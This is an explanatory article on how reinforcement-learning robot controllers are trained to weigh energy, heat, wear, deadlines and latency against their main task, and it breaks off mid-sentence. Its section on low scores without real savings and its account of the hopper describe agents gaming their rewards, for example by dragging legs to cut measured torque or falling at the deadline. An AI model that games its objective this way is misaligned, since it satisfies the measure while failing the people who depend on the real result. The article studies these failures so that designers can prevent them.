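# How learned agents trade off energy, time and hardware wear against their main task

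## Why must an agent be told to save energy, time and hardware?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its future scores. Engineers now train the controllers of many walking, flying and grasping robots this way. The score normally describes one main task, such as moving forward or holding a pole upright. The robot's owner also wants the battery to last, the job to finish in good time, the controls to respond quickly and the gears to survive. These are secondary requirements, which the agent should meet while doing its main task. They often conflict with that task, and the difficulty is to include them in training without losing more performance on the task than necessary.

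Saving energy matters because batteries limit how long a robot can work. According to *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025), the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, typically walks for one to four hours on a charge and then needs an hour or two to recharge. In September 2026 the Korean research institute KAIST presented RAIBO2, a four-legged robot that had run a full marathon on one charge in four hours and twenty minutes. Lighter legs, more efficient motors and a bigger battery helped, and so did training. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that the engineers rewarded the controller for setting the feet down softly and for not slipping or overheating. A reward for speed alone would have discouraged hard footfalls, slipping and overheating only when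 they slowed the robot down.

### States, actions and rewards

In a cart-pole, the standard small example, a motorised cart slides along a short track and carries a pendulum that swings freely on a hinge. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained one controller to swing the pendulum up and another to balance it there. For the balancing task, the state, which describes the situation at one moment, consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Every hundredth of a second, the agent chooses an action, which is a motor voltage from −10 to 10 volts. The reward at each step is 1 if the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical, and 0 otherwise.

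The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In practice it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. Xu and Tran set γ to 0.99. At a hundred steps per second, a reward one second away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate one. During training, their balancing policy output a mean and a spread, and the program drew the voltage at random from that distribution so that the agent tried different actions. The training algorithm adjusted the network to make actions with better returns more likely. Training stopped once the policy could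 balance the pendulum for 20 seconds in 95% of attempts.

Voltage appears nowhere in that balancing reward. A policy that holds the pendulum up with light corrections and a policy that slams the motor from one limit to the other earn exactly the same return, provided the pendulum stays up. Time can drop out in a similar way. If a delivery robot earns 1 on arrival and nothing else, and γ equals 1, then arriving after ten minutes is worth as much as arriving after one. (A discount factor below 1 does favour the earlier arrival, though by an amount that the designer may never have thought about.)

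Most robot training takes place in simulation, which makes the omissions worse. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes, in simulation's favour, that a simulated robot cannot hurt anyone and that one graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once. Engineers then transfer the finished policy to a real machine, whose motors, sensors and contacts with the ground never quite match the simulated ones. One common precaution is domain randomisation, which *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes as training on perturbed simulators so that the policy tolerates the variation. But this varies only what the simulator already models, such as friction, and does not add a missing battery. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely model batteries, because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age in complicated ways, and that they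 typically leave out wear and the effects of heat as well. Most simulators therefore lack even the crude signal that a real robot gets when a flat battery or a stripped gear ends the episode and stops the reward.

### What the reward omits is free

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and so will probably knock over a vase in its way. It argues that an objective about one part of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) formalises this with a robot whose objective counts only some of the attributes a person cares about, when improvements in all of them draw on the same limited resources. Under the paper's assumptions, enough optimisation can drive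 the person's true utility arbitrarily low. The theorem overstates the danger to a robot, because the proof lets the neglected attributes fall without limit, while the damage to a gearbox is limited. But the same mechanism applies, since an agent has no reason to conserve anything that doesn't affect its objective.

In robot control the standard symptom is bang-bang control, the rapid switching between extreme commands. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a classical result from optimal control theory. Take a single motor whose push a can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose that the push enters the equations of motion in direct proportion. At every instant the best push is the one that maximises

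k·a − c(a)

where k says how much future reward improves with a little more push in the positive direction, and c(a) is what the reward function charges for pushing.

If c(a) is zero, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum over the allowed range is at one of the ends. The best command is full forward when k is positive and full reverse when k is negative, however small k is. Each time k changes sign, the command jumps across the whole range. With a penalty equal to the size of the push, c(a) = |a|, the motor stays off while k is between −1 and 1 but still goes to full power outside that range. With a squared penalty, c(a) = a², the best command is a = k/2, up to the limits of the range, so the agent pushes gently when pushing makes little difference to the task.

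Learned policies behave much as this predicts. Seyde and colleagues took four well-known learning algorithms and replaced the usual policy, which can choose any value in a motor's range, with one that could choose only the two extremes. The restricted policies generally did about as well as the normal ones on a set of simulated benchmark tasks. The normal policies also drifted to the extremes on several tasks. Most of those tasks had no penalty for effort. In one version of the cart-pole task that did have a penalty, the restricted policy did worse because it couldn't make small corrections.

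*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of this effort is waste in three simulated tasks: cart-pole swing-up, humanoid standing and humanoid walking. It compared three agents on each task. The first was trained on the task reward alone. The second was trained on the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low control effort. The third minimised control effort subject to a task floor, a constraint that its average reward should reach 0.9 out of a possible 1. The table gives the average task reward per step, followed by the average control cost, over whole episodes.

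| Simulated task | Task reward only | Original reward with fixed bonus | Task floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.885 / 1.918 | 0.895 / 0.733 | 0.891 / 0.302 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.964 / 37.19 | 0.952 / 27.52 | 0.961 / 5.608 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.953 / 26.84 | 0.957 / 29.57 | 0.869 / 21.60 |

On the cart-pole, the agent that saw only the task reward used more than six times as much control effort as the agent with the floor and did no better at the task. The ratio was nearly the same for the standing humanoid. The gap was wider in the second half of each cart-pole episode, when the pole is already up. There, the reward-only agent had a control effort of 1.459 and a reward of 1.000, compared with 0.013 and 0.998 for the agent with the floor. Bohez and colleagues note that switching from one extreme of control to the other is the best solution during the swing-up,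 so some of the violent control is useful.

In the walking task, the agent with the floor used about a fifth less effort but earned less reward, because the easiest way to walk with less effort is to walk more slowly. With the fixed bonus, control cost was slightly higher than with no bonus. So an agent can drop a lot of effort in the first two tasks without losing reward, but in walking somebody has to decide how much speed a unit of effort is worth. In all three rows, control cost is the size of the control signal, which is a proxy for energy and wear and does not measure either.

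Xu and Tran's first controller for swinging up a pendulum on a cart worked in simulation but broke the real rig. It took the motor from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke about two seconds into the run. The reward did penalize effort, subtracting 0.01 times the square of the voltage at every step, but full voltage subtracted only 1 per step, while a pendulum hanging straight down subtracted 10. The voltage penalty also ignored how fast the voltage changed, so ten volts forward followed by ten volts back was penalized the same as a steady ten. Their balancing controller, whose reward had no voltage term, ran on the same rig without trouble. Leaving a penalty out of the reward makes damage possible, but whether damage occurs depends on the task.

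The repair was a low-pass filter, which smooths the command before it reaches the motor. At each step the voltage moved only one thirtieth of the way towards the value the policy output. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) warns that such filters make a robot markedly slower to respond to a disturbance. The most common method on legged robots is instead to penalize the rate at which the actions change. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), which concerns whole-body control of a humanoid, removing such penalties helped the robot track the motions it was meant to follow. But it also made the commands more jittery, raising their high-frequency share sevenfold, from 0.009 to 0.063.

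### Four ways to specify a secondary requirement

Researchers tell an agent about a cost in four main ways. A penalty multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the task reward. A constraint sets either a maximum cost or a minimum task return, and the agent does as well as it can within that limit. Strict priority ranks the objectives, so that the agent saves energy only when it can do so without reducing task performance; Peri and colleagues describe the aim as spending the least energy necessary to complete the task. A Pareto front is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and a designer who computes it can let the user choose among them after training.

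### The patrol robot

A made-up robot, simple enough to work out by hand, makes it possible to compare the four. It patrols a long corridor and can hold any speed v from 0 to 2 metres per second. Its reward each second equals its speed. Its power draw in watts is

P(v) = 20 + 40v²

so the computer and sensors take 20 watts even when it stands still, and movement costs more and more as the speed rises. The owner wants the average draw to be at most 60 watts.

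An agent trained only to maximise its reward will drive at its top speed of 2 metres per second and draw 180 watts, three times the 60-watt limit. The battery then lasts a third as long as it would at the limit.

With the limit in force, 20 + 40v² may not exceed 60, so the highest steady speed allowed is 1 metre per second. The robot also travels further on one charge at this speed. At 2 metres per second, its charge would last a third as long, so it would cover only two thirds of the distance. The limit applies only to average power, so the robot could also alternate between sprints and rests. If it spent half the time at a standstill and half at 1.41 metres per second, it would draw 60 watts on average, but its average speed would be only 0.71 metres per second. Because power rises faster than speed, any mixture of speeds with the same average draw covers less ground than a steady 1 metre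 per second.

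## How are energy use and hardware wear measured?

On a real robot, the power drawn from the battery is its voltage times its current, and sensors can measure both. But most training takes place in simulators that have no battery, so designers estimate power from quantities the simulator computes, mainly each joint's torque (the twisting force, in newton metres) and turning speed (in radians per second). Wear is harder to measure than energy, even on a real machine, because no ordinary sensor measures how much life a gear has left.

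### From torque to watts

The most direct estimate is mechanical power, the torque τ at each joint times its speed ω, added up over all the joints:

mechanical power = τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + …

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, penalised this sum on the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. When a motor brakes, its torque opposes its motion and the product is negative, so the sum falls as if all the braking energy went back into the battery. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained a 70-centimetre humanoid to walk and ignored the signs of the products, so braking was penalised as much as pushing. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out friction and heat. Both measures are zero when a motor holds a load still, even though current is running through its windings.

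For that reason Peri and colleagues add up the absolute torques, |τ₁| + |τ₂| + …, and leave speed out. The current in a motor is proportional to its torque, so they use this sum as a stand-in for the current drawn from the battery. They note that the sum doesn't account for differences in motors or gear ratios. Other designers penalise squared torque. The heat in a motor's windings is the current squared times the resistance, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat.

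Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, worked out how these quantities combine on a Unitree Go2 by comparing its torques and joint speeds with the power it drew. With the motors at 25 °C, their formula for the total in watts is

P = 43.9 + 0.494(τ₁² + τ₂² + …) + (τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + …)

The first term is the power drawn at rest, the second is the power lost as heat, and the third is mechanical power, which counts braking energy as returned to the battery. The formula divides the torques of the lower-leg motors by 1.917 before squaring them because those motors have extra gearing. The typical error was 1.4 watts when the robot stood and 3.4 watts when it walked.

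This formula does not include absolute torque. Torque sets the current inside a motor, but the electronics between the battery and the motor change the voltage, so the current leaving the battery depends on power. Three made-up cases, calculated with the Go2's constants, show how much the measures can differ.

| Case | Mechanical power | Summed torque | Heat | Battery power above idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
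| One motor holds 10 N m without moving | 0 W | 10 N m | 49.4 W | 49.4 W |
| Two motors hold 5 N m each without moving | 0 W | 10 N m | 24.7 W | 24.7 W |
| One motor exerts 2 N m while turning at 10 rad/s | 20 W | 2 N m | 2.0 W | 22.0 W |

Mechanical power is zero except for the turning motor, which draws the least from the battery. Summed torque is the same for the two cases of holding still, although one draws twice as much power as the other. Squared torque is accurate for those two cases but leaves out nine tenths of the power the turning motor uses.

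On a real Go2, summed torque was a fair guide to whether current draw would fall, but a poor guide to how much. Peri and colleagues trained a policy to lower summed torque. On a rubber floor, it applied 14% less torque than the factory controller and drew 13% less current. On concrete, it applied 13% less torque but drew only 4% less current, averaged over two trials.

### Energy per second or energy per metre

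Even with the right figure for power, a designer has to choose what to divide it by. For the patrol robot, the energy used per metre is the power divided by the speed:

E(v) = P(v)/v = 20/v + 40v joules per metre

| Speed | Power | Energy per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 22.5 W | 90 J |
| 0.71 m/s | 40 W | 57 J |
| 1 m/s | 60 W | 60 J |
| 2 m/s | 180 W | 90 J |

An agent that minimises energy per second should stand still and draw 20 watts. An agent that minimises energy per metre should drive at about 0.71 metres per second, where the two terms of E(v) are equal. Energy per metre rises below that speed because the computer and sensors run for longer over each metre, and above it because movement takes more energy. The robot uses the same energy per metre at 0.25 and 2 metres per second, although its power differs by a factor of eight. The owner's limit of 60 watts allows 1 metre per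 second, which is 41% faster than the most efficient speed and uses 6% more energy per metre.

Energy per metre is hard to include in a reward because it is a ratio of two totals, while a return is a sum over steps. Suppose the patrol robot spends half its time at 0.5 metres per second and half at 1.5. It draws 70 watts on average and covers 1 metre per second on average, so it uses 70 joules per metre. But a reward that subtracted E(v), the energy per metre at the current speed, every second would subtract an average of only 66.7. The penalty would also be infinite whenever the robot stood still.

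To compare machines of different sizes, engineers divide energy per metre by the robot's weight as well. The result, which has no unit, is the cost of transport:

cost of transport = P / (m·g·v)

Here m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Ségas and colleagues trained a policy to keep the Go2's motors cool and had the robot walk with a 5 kg load, which brought the total mass to 21.2 kg. The robot drew 142 watts and covered 10 kilometres in 174 minutes, or 0.96 metres per second, which gives a cost of transport of 0.71. With a baseline policy trained without regard to motor temperature, it drew 244 watts and had a cost of transport of 1.24.

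Those figures include the power drawn at rest, which many published figures leave out. In simulation, the A1 policies of Fu and colleagues used 30.7 units of mechanical energy (presumably joules) per metre when walking at 0.35 metres per second, 41.2 when trotting at 0.97 and 90.7 when bouncing at 1.44. By this measure, the slow walk uses the least energy. But if the A1's electronics drew the Go2's 43.9 watts, the totals would be about 155, 86 and 121 joules per metre, and the trot would use the least. A policy trained to minimise mechanical energy per metre can therefore settle on a slower speed than the one that draws the least battery energy per metre.

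### Fitting the measure to a real battery

In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a model learned from battery readings. They started with a policy trained in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, while recording the battery current 50 times a second. They then trained a neural network to predict that current from the torques and speeds of the motors. Back in simulation, they trained the policy further with the predicted current as a penalty. They tested the six most promising policies on the robot, added the new readings to the data and repeated the cycle. Four rounds took 384,000 samples, or a little over two hours of recording.

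For comparison, they also trained the original policy further with a standard formula, which adds up heat and mechanical power for each motor and counts a negative total as zero. They tested 24 policies from each approach on the robot. Each test alternated between the new policy and the original every 80 seconds, so that a warming motor or a draining battery would not favour either. The table gives the reduction in power excluding the draw with idle motors, then the reduction in total power.

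| Speed | Standard formula | Model fitted to the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 11.8% / 8.3% | 28.4% / 19.6% |
| 0.8 m/s | 6.2% / 4.5% | 27.0% / 20.3% |
| 1.1 m/s | 5.0% / 3.9% | 24.2% / 19.4% |

Across the policies tested, the savings the formula predicted correlated negatively with the savings measured, and many policies that it predicted would save power used more. The learned model's predictions correlated positively but loosely, so Nai and colleagues still had to try several policies on the robot to find the best. All of the percentages come from one robot model on flat ground.

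A formula with the same two components worked better for Ségas and colleagues, coming within a few watts of the measured power. However, they fitted the heat coefficient to their own robot's battery readings and counted braking energy as returned. Either difference, or the different robot, could explain the better fit. Both studies checked their estimates against battery measurements.

### Heat

Total energy use doesn't show whether any single motor is close to overheating. The Go2 shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. With a 5 kg load, the baseline policy of Ségas and colleagues ran for only 19 minutes before the robot shut down. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found that the hip motors of a wheeled version reached the overheating limit under the manufacturer's controller. They compared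 groups of joints by the time-average of squared torque, which reflects overheating better than a sum over the whole robot.

Temperature is a poor training signal because it changes slowly. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a Go2 motor's temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, although it would eventually raise it by about 20 degrees. Training episodes often last only seconds, so good and bad walking produce nearly the same temperatures. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a thermal model into the simulator and penalised overheating. Their robot kept its motors below the limit on long walks with a 3 kg load, but it used cautious postures even when the motors were cool, which made it perform worse on steep slopes and stairs. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal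 Locomotion Performance*, Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of over-caution to designers weighting temperature penalties heavily.

Ségas and colleagues instead penalised a forecast of motor temperature. They used roughly the last second of torques and joint speeds to calculate the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. This forecast responds within a single stride. They then combined the twelve motors' forecasts so that the hottest motors dominated the penalty. The real robot walked under the resulting policy until its battery was empty, and its hottest motor was still 14 °C below the limit. On simulated stairs, the policy followed speed commands 18–19% less accurately.

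A squared-torque penalty alone achieved most of the new reward's temperature reduction. In simulation with the 5 kg load, the hottest motor was forecast to reach 131 °C under the baseline, 80 °C when the baseline had a strong squared-torque penalty and 72 °C with the new reward. Squared torque leaves out the friction that heats a joint as it turns, about 0.24 watts per radian per second on the Go2, and it does not distinguish a load spread over several motors from the same total concentrated in one. Thermometer readings confirmed the lower temperatures in these experiments. It is reasonable to infer that cooler motors last longer, but nobody in the study tested this.

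### Impacts and abrupt commands

A single overload can break a gear while barely changing the average load. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes small humanoids at Google DeepMind whose knee gears broke when the robots ran and kicked, because of the shock of a foot hitting the ground or the ball. The team added a penalty on knee torques above 5 newton metres, summed over time. The simulated motor could exert at most 4.1 newton metres, so the penalty applied to impacts rather than to the motor's own torque.

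After this change and a second one that kept the robot upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears" and still played well. This is the closest the robot studies here come to a measured effect on wear, but the main article gives no counts of breakages before and after the changes. The penalty on knee impacts did not protect other parts. The hip joints still worked loose and the joint sensors lost their calibration, so the robots' performance fell quickly without regular maintenance.

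Huang and colleagues penalised impacts at the foot, through any contact force above 50 newtons. Their robot weighs about 47 newtons, so standing on one leg costs nothing and a hard landing does. They also penalised abrupt commands with two terms (and a small third one for the size of the command):

(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² + (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

The first term is the squared change since the last command aₜ₋₁, and the second is the squared change in that change. A command that rises steadily by 0.1 per step receives a penalty of 0.01 per step, while one that flips between 1 and −1 at every step receives 4 + 16 = 20. The voltage penalty on Xu and Tran's cart did not cover this kind of chatter, and the plastic wheel later broke.

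In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) worked with a four-rotor racing drone whose earlier learned controllers oscillated so fast that the motors overheated or the drone could not fly. They penalised the distance between the policy's outputs in successive states, and also between its outputs in nearly identical states so that sensor noise would not shake the motors. Power consumption on the real drone fell by almost 80%. Reducing wear was one of their reasons for wanting smooth control, but the 80% figure measures only power, so the benefit to the hardware is inferred.

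A large command that never changes is perfectly smooth, so measures of smoothness miss it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) found that agents trained with these two penalties sometimes commanded excessive thrust.

To prevent this, the same work added a term that pulls each rotor's thrust towards a quarter of the drone's weight, the amount needed to hover.

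Energy and wear penalties overlap more than you would expect from their formulas. When Fu and colleagues penalised only mechanical energy in simulation, torques, changes in torque, joint speeds and foot slipping also fell during training. These are the usual proxies for wear, so the result doesn't show that wear itself fell.

### Wear that depends on the past

Metal parts crack after many cycles of loading and unloading, and large cycles do far more damage than small ones. Engineers find the cycles in an irregular load record with rainflow counting, which Endo and Matsuishi proposed in the late 1960s, according to *Fatigue Loads Estimation Through a Simple Stochastic Model* (2014). The method pairs rises in load with falls of the same size and also counts small cycles that occur within large ones. *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (2014) describes the usual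 next step, the Palmgren–Miner rule, which assigns damage to each cycle and sums it.

Batteries age in a similar way as they charge and discharge. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the damage from one cycle as

f(δ) = α·e^(βδ)

where δ is the depth of the cycle as a fraction of full charge, and α and β depend on the battery's chemistry. Suppose a battery goes from full down to 40%, up to 60%, down to 20% and back to full. Rainflow counting finds a small cycle, between 40% and 60%, inside a large one between 100% and 20%. If β is 5, a value chosen only for illustration, the large cycle does e³, or about 20, times as much damage as the small one.

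For example, two batteries might both be at 50% charge and about to discharge by one more percentage point. The first came straight down from full, so the step deepens a cycle from 50% to 51%. The second fell to 40%, rose to 60% and is now discharging again, so the step deepens a small cycle from 10% to 11%. With β at 5, the step adds about seven times as much damage to the first battery as to the second. A cost calculated only from the charge and the action would be the same for both batteries, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

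Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains everything the reward depends on, so one remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost* (2021) adds the charge levels at the last three switching points, where the battery changed from charging to discharging or back. Each step can then be assigned a cost for the damage it adds, and the paper proves that these costs sum exactly to the total from counting whole cycles.

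Srinivasa and colleagues trained an agent to divide work among a group of batteries that help keep an electricity grid stable. The agent learned from an approximate reward for shallow cycles that uses only the latest switching point. They then evaluated the finished policy with a full rainflow count and found less damage than under the baseline schedules. This damage was also calculated, since no physical battery aged in the experiment, and the formula omits temperature and charging speed.

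Wind turbines raise the same difficulty over longer periods. In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to turn three simulated turbines slightly away from the wind. This steers the slow, turbulent air behind one turbine away from the next and raises the total power, but it can increase blade fatigue. A neural network estimated the fatigue load from the wind over the previous ten minutes, and the agents received a penalty if the highest load rose more than 10%, 20% or 30% above that of an ordinary controller.

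The agents acted every ten seconds, and each action affected the fatigue estimate for the next sixty decisions. They observed the wind and their own angle, with running averages of both, but not the accumulated load. In turbulence they had not been trained on, the agents with the 10% limit produced more power than those with the 20% limit, but only by exceeding their limit. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for wind farms, uses a simpler penalty at each step, based on turbulence and on how unevenly the wind hits a turbine. This penalty is easier to learn from but does not count load cycles. Both papers estimate fatigue from simulated wind, without inspecting any blades.

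### Low scores without real savings

An agent learns to lower whatever measure its reward penalises, but it may do so in a way the designer did not intend. In early experiments, Peri and colleagues trained the Go2 to use less torque without also rewarding it for moving like the factory controller. One policy raised the body as high as it could. Straighter legs carry the robot's weight with less torque but leave the joints less room to move, so the robot kept up its speed with short, rapid steps. The reward did not penalise these rapid steps because summed torque does not account for joint speed. Another policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two. When the reward also favoured symmetrical movement, the robot hopped. Some of these gaits were impossible or unsafe on the real machine.

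A high stance can be a legitimate way to save energy. The policy that Ségas and colleagues trained also stood tall on straighter legs, and they had deliberately removed the reward term that fixed the body's height. Their robot climbed real stairs, and its measured battery power was 42% lower than the baseline's at about the same speed. Torque measurements alone could not have distinguished this stance from one that was not useful.

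They also closed two loopholes in advance. In their thermal model, air flowing past a moving robot cools its motors. They calculated this cooling from the commanded speed so that a policy couldn't lower its forecast temperatures by walking faster than commanded. They decided against penalising temperature differences between motors, because a policy could reduce those by heating the cooler ones. Nai and colleagues faced a similar risk with their learned battery model, which is reliable only for movements like those in its training data. They limited how much the policy could change in each round of training, then measured the current again.

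## How are mission time and latency built into the learning problem?

Requirements about time come in three forms, and each needs a different change to the learning problem. A delivery robot should arrive soon, so every second counts against it. It may have to arrive before a shop closes, so it needs to know how much time is left. It must also react quickly when somebody steps in front of it, which depends on the delay between its sensors and its motors.

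### The price of a step

A designer can make an agent hurry by subtracting a fixed penalty c from its reward at every step until it finishes. If reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor γ equals 1, an agent that arrives after N steps has a return of 1 − cN. The designer can instead drop the penalty and set γ below 1, which makes the return γᴺ. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observe that people commonly keep γ below 1 to prioritize early rewards, even when episodes have a fixed length.

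Discounting therefore implicitly penalizes time, because each extra step of delay reduces the return. The table compares this reduction, for a γ of 0.99, with a step penalty of 0.005.

| Steps to goal | Return, γ = 0.99 | Price of a step | Return, step cost 0.005 | Price of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.0061 | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
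| 200 | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 0.00 | 0.005 |

Under discounting, an agent has the least reason to hurry when it is far from its goal. The effect of delay also scales with the reward, so each step of delay reduces the return 50 times as much for a goal reward of 50 as for a reward of 1. A fixed penalty per step doesn't depend on distance or reward, which makes it easier to set deliberately, but it can make the return negative. With a goal reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.005 per step, a robot 250 steps from its goal would get −0.25 for driving there and about 0 for immediately driving off a ledge, unless the designer also penalised the fall.

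Either discounting or a step cost can make an agent take risks. Suppose a safe route takes 100 steps, while a shortcut takes 50 but sometimes ends in failure. With γ at 0.99, the agent prefers the shortcut whenever it works more than 61% of the time, because delaying the reward by 50 steps cuts its value to about 61%. Few owners would knowingly accept a 39% chance of losing the parcel to save 50 steps. With the step cost of 0.005, the shortcut has to work more than 75% of the time.

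Discounting also applies per step, not per second, so its effect depends on how often the agent acts. In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 for a model car that acts 30 times a second and 0.97 for a Unitree Go1 that acts 50 times a second. A reward one second away therefore counts for 4% of an immediate one on the car and 22% on the Go1. Costs are discounted at the same rate as rewards, so the agent underweights later damage from wear. With γ at 0.99, a gear that will break in 200 steps counts for 13% as much as one that breaks now.

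A price on time can be combined with a price on energy. The patrol robot uses 20/v + 40v joules per metre. If its owner values each second at w joules, the total cost per metre becomes

(20 + w)/v + 40v

so time has the same effect as extra idle power. The best speed is √((20 + w)/40), which rises from 0.71 metres per second when w is 0 to 1 when w is 20. At a w of 140, the robot should drive at its top speed.

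### Deadlines

With a deadline, arriving ten minutes early is worth no more than arriving one minute early, and arriving late may be worth nothing. Suppose the patrol robot is 300 metres from a door that is about to close. With 300 seconds left, it can drive at 1 metre per second and draw 60 watts, but with 150 seconds left, it must drive at 2 metres per second and draw 180 watts. A policy that observes only the robot's position can't choose the right speed in both cases, so the state has to include the time remaining.

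Pardo and colleagues built several small problems to show this. In one, a car waits in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and trying again if nothing happens. After training, an agent with a clock had learned to adapt in this way, while agents without one had settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

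Without a clock, an agent can also learn the wrong values for positions. Many algorithms estimate the value of a position from the estimated value of the next one. In a small grid with two goals, episodes lasted three steps, and each move carried a penalty of 1, while standing still carried none. Without a clock, the estimates mixed visits that had time left with visits that had none, so positions too far from any goal still looked valuable. The agent always set off for the nearest goal and took a penalty for every move, even when it could not get there in time, whereas the agent with a clock stood still in those cases.

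Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time, as a single number, to the input of a standard algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks. This improved performance on several of them, most clearly when γ was 1, where the algorithm often failed to learn properly without the time input.

An agent that knows its deadline will also exploit it. A simulated one-legged hopper learned to throw itself forward and fall just as its time ran out, which added a little distance. The fall could damage a real robot, but it comes too late to affect the return. This behaviour is appropriate only if the mission ends at the time limit. Often the limit is there only because short episodes give the agent more varied experience. In that case, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the final state to the return, as though the episode had continued. A hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping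 for at least a million steps.

### The delay between sensing and acting

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it chooses an action, but the standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that they stay still, as in a board game. *TriFinger* (2020), which describes a three-fingered robot hand, points out that an action starting at the moment of an observation cannot depend on it, because the controller needs time to compute. Sensors and radio links add further delay.

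In a simple example, a cart can move one place left, move one place right or stay still at each step, and every command takes effect one step late. The target is at 0 and the cart starts at 1. A policy that always moves towards the target commands a move left, observes that the cart is still at 1, and commands another. The first move brings the cart to 0 and the second carries it on to −1. It then overshoots in the other direction in the same way. The cart swings back and forth forever, which wastes energy and wears out the motor.

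Adding the pending command to the state solves this problem. The agent can then work out that the cart is about to reach 0 and send no more commands. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this works in general when the agent takes exactly one step to choose an action. If sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ the action already under way, the agent chooses its next action from the pair (sₜ, aₜ). The pair contains everything that determines what happens next, so the problem is again an ordinary decision problem and the usual algorithms apply.

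According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), constant sensing and action delays have the same effect, and the agent's state must include one past action for each step of the combined delay. Sukhija and colleagues' model car had a delay of about 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 steps at 30 steps a second, so they added the last three actions to the state. Each action has a steering and a throttle value, so the state grew from six numbers to twelve.

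A larger state can make learning much slower. Ramstedt and Pal ran the popular Soft Actor-Critic algorithm on simulated tasks with and without a one-step delay. It did worse with the delay, even though the state included the pending action, because it had to learn from experience that a new command affects nothing until the next step. A modified algorithm with this fact built in did better. Neither adding the pending action to the state nor modifying the algorithm shortens the delay, so a robot still can't respond to a push until the delay has passed.

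### Deciding less often

A larger network takes longer to run, so it can make fewer decisions per second. According to *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), frequent decisions limit the damage from any single bad one but make it harder to work out which of them deserves the credit for a good result. When the rate was reduced from 31 decisions a second to 8, the paper's own controller kept most of its performance, while the other controllers lost more.

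Most robots decide at a fixed rate, fast enough for the worst moment, and so spend a lot of computation on moments when nothing is happening. Sukhija and colleagues trained agents to choose both an action u and the number of steps d for which to hold it. Each decision earns

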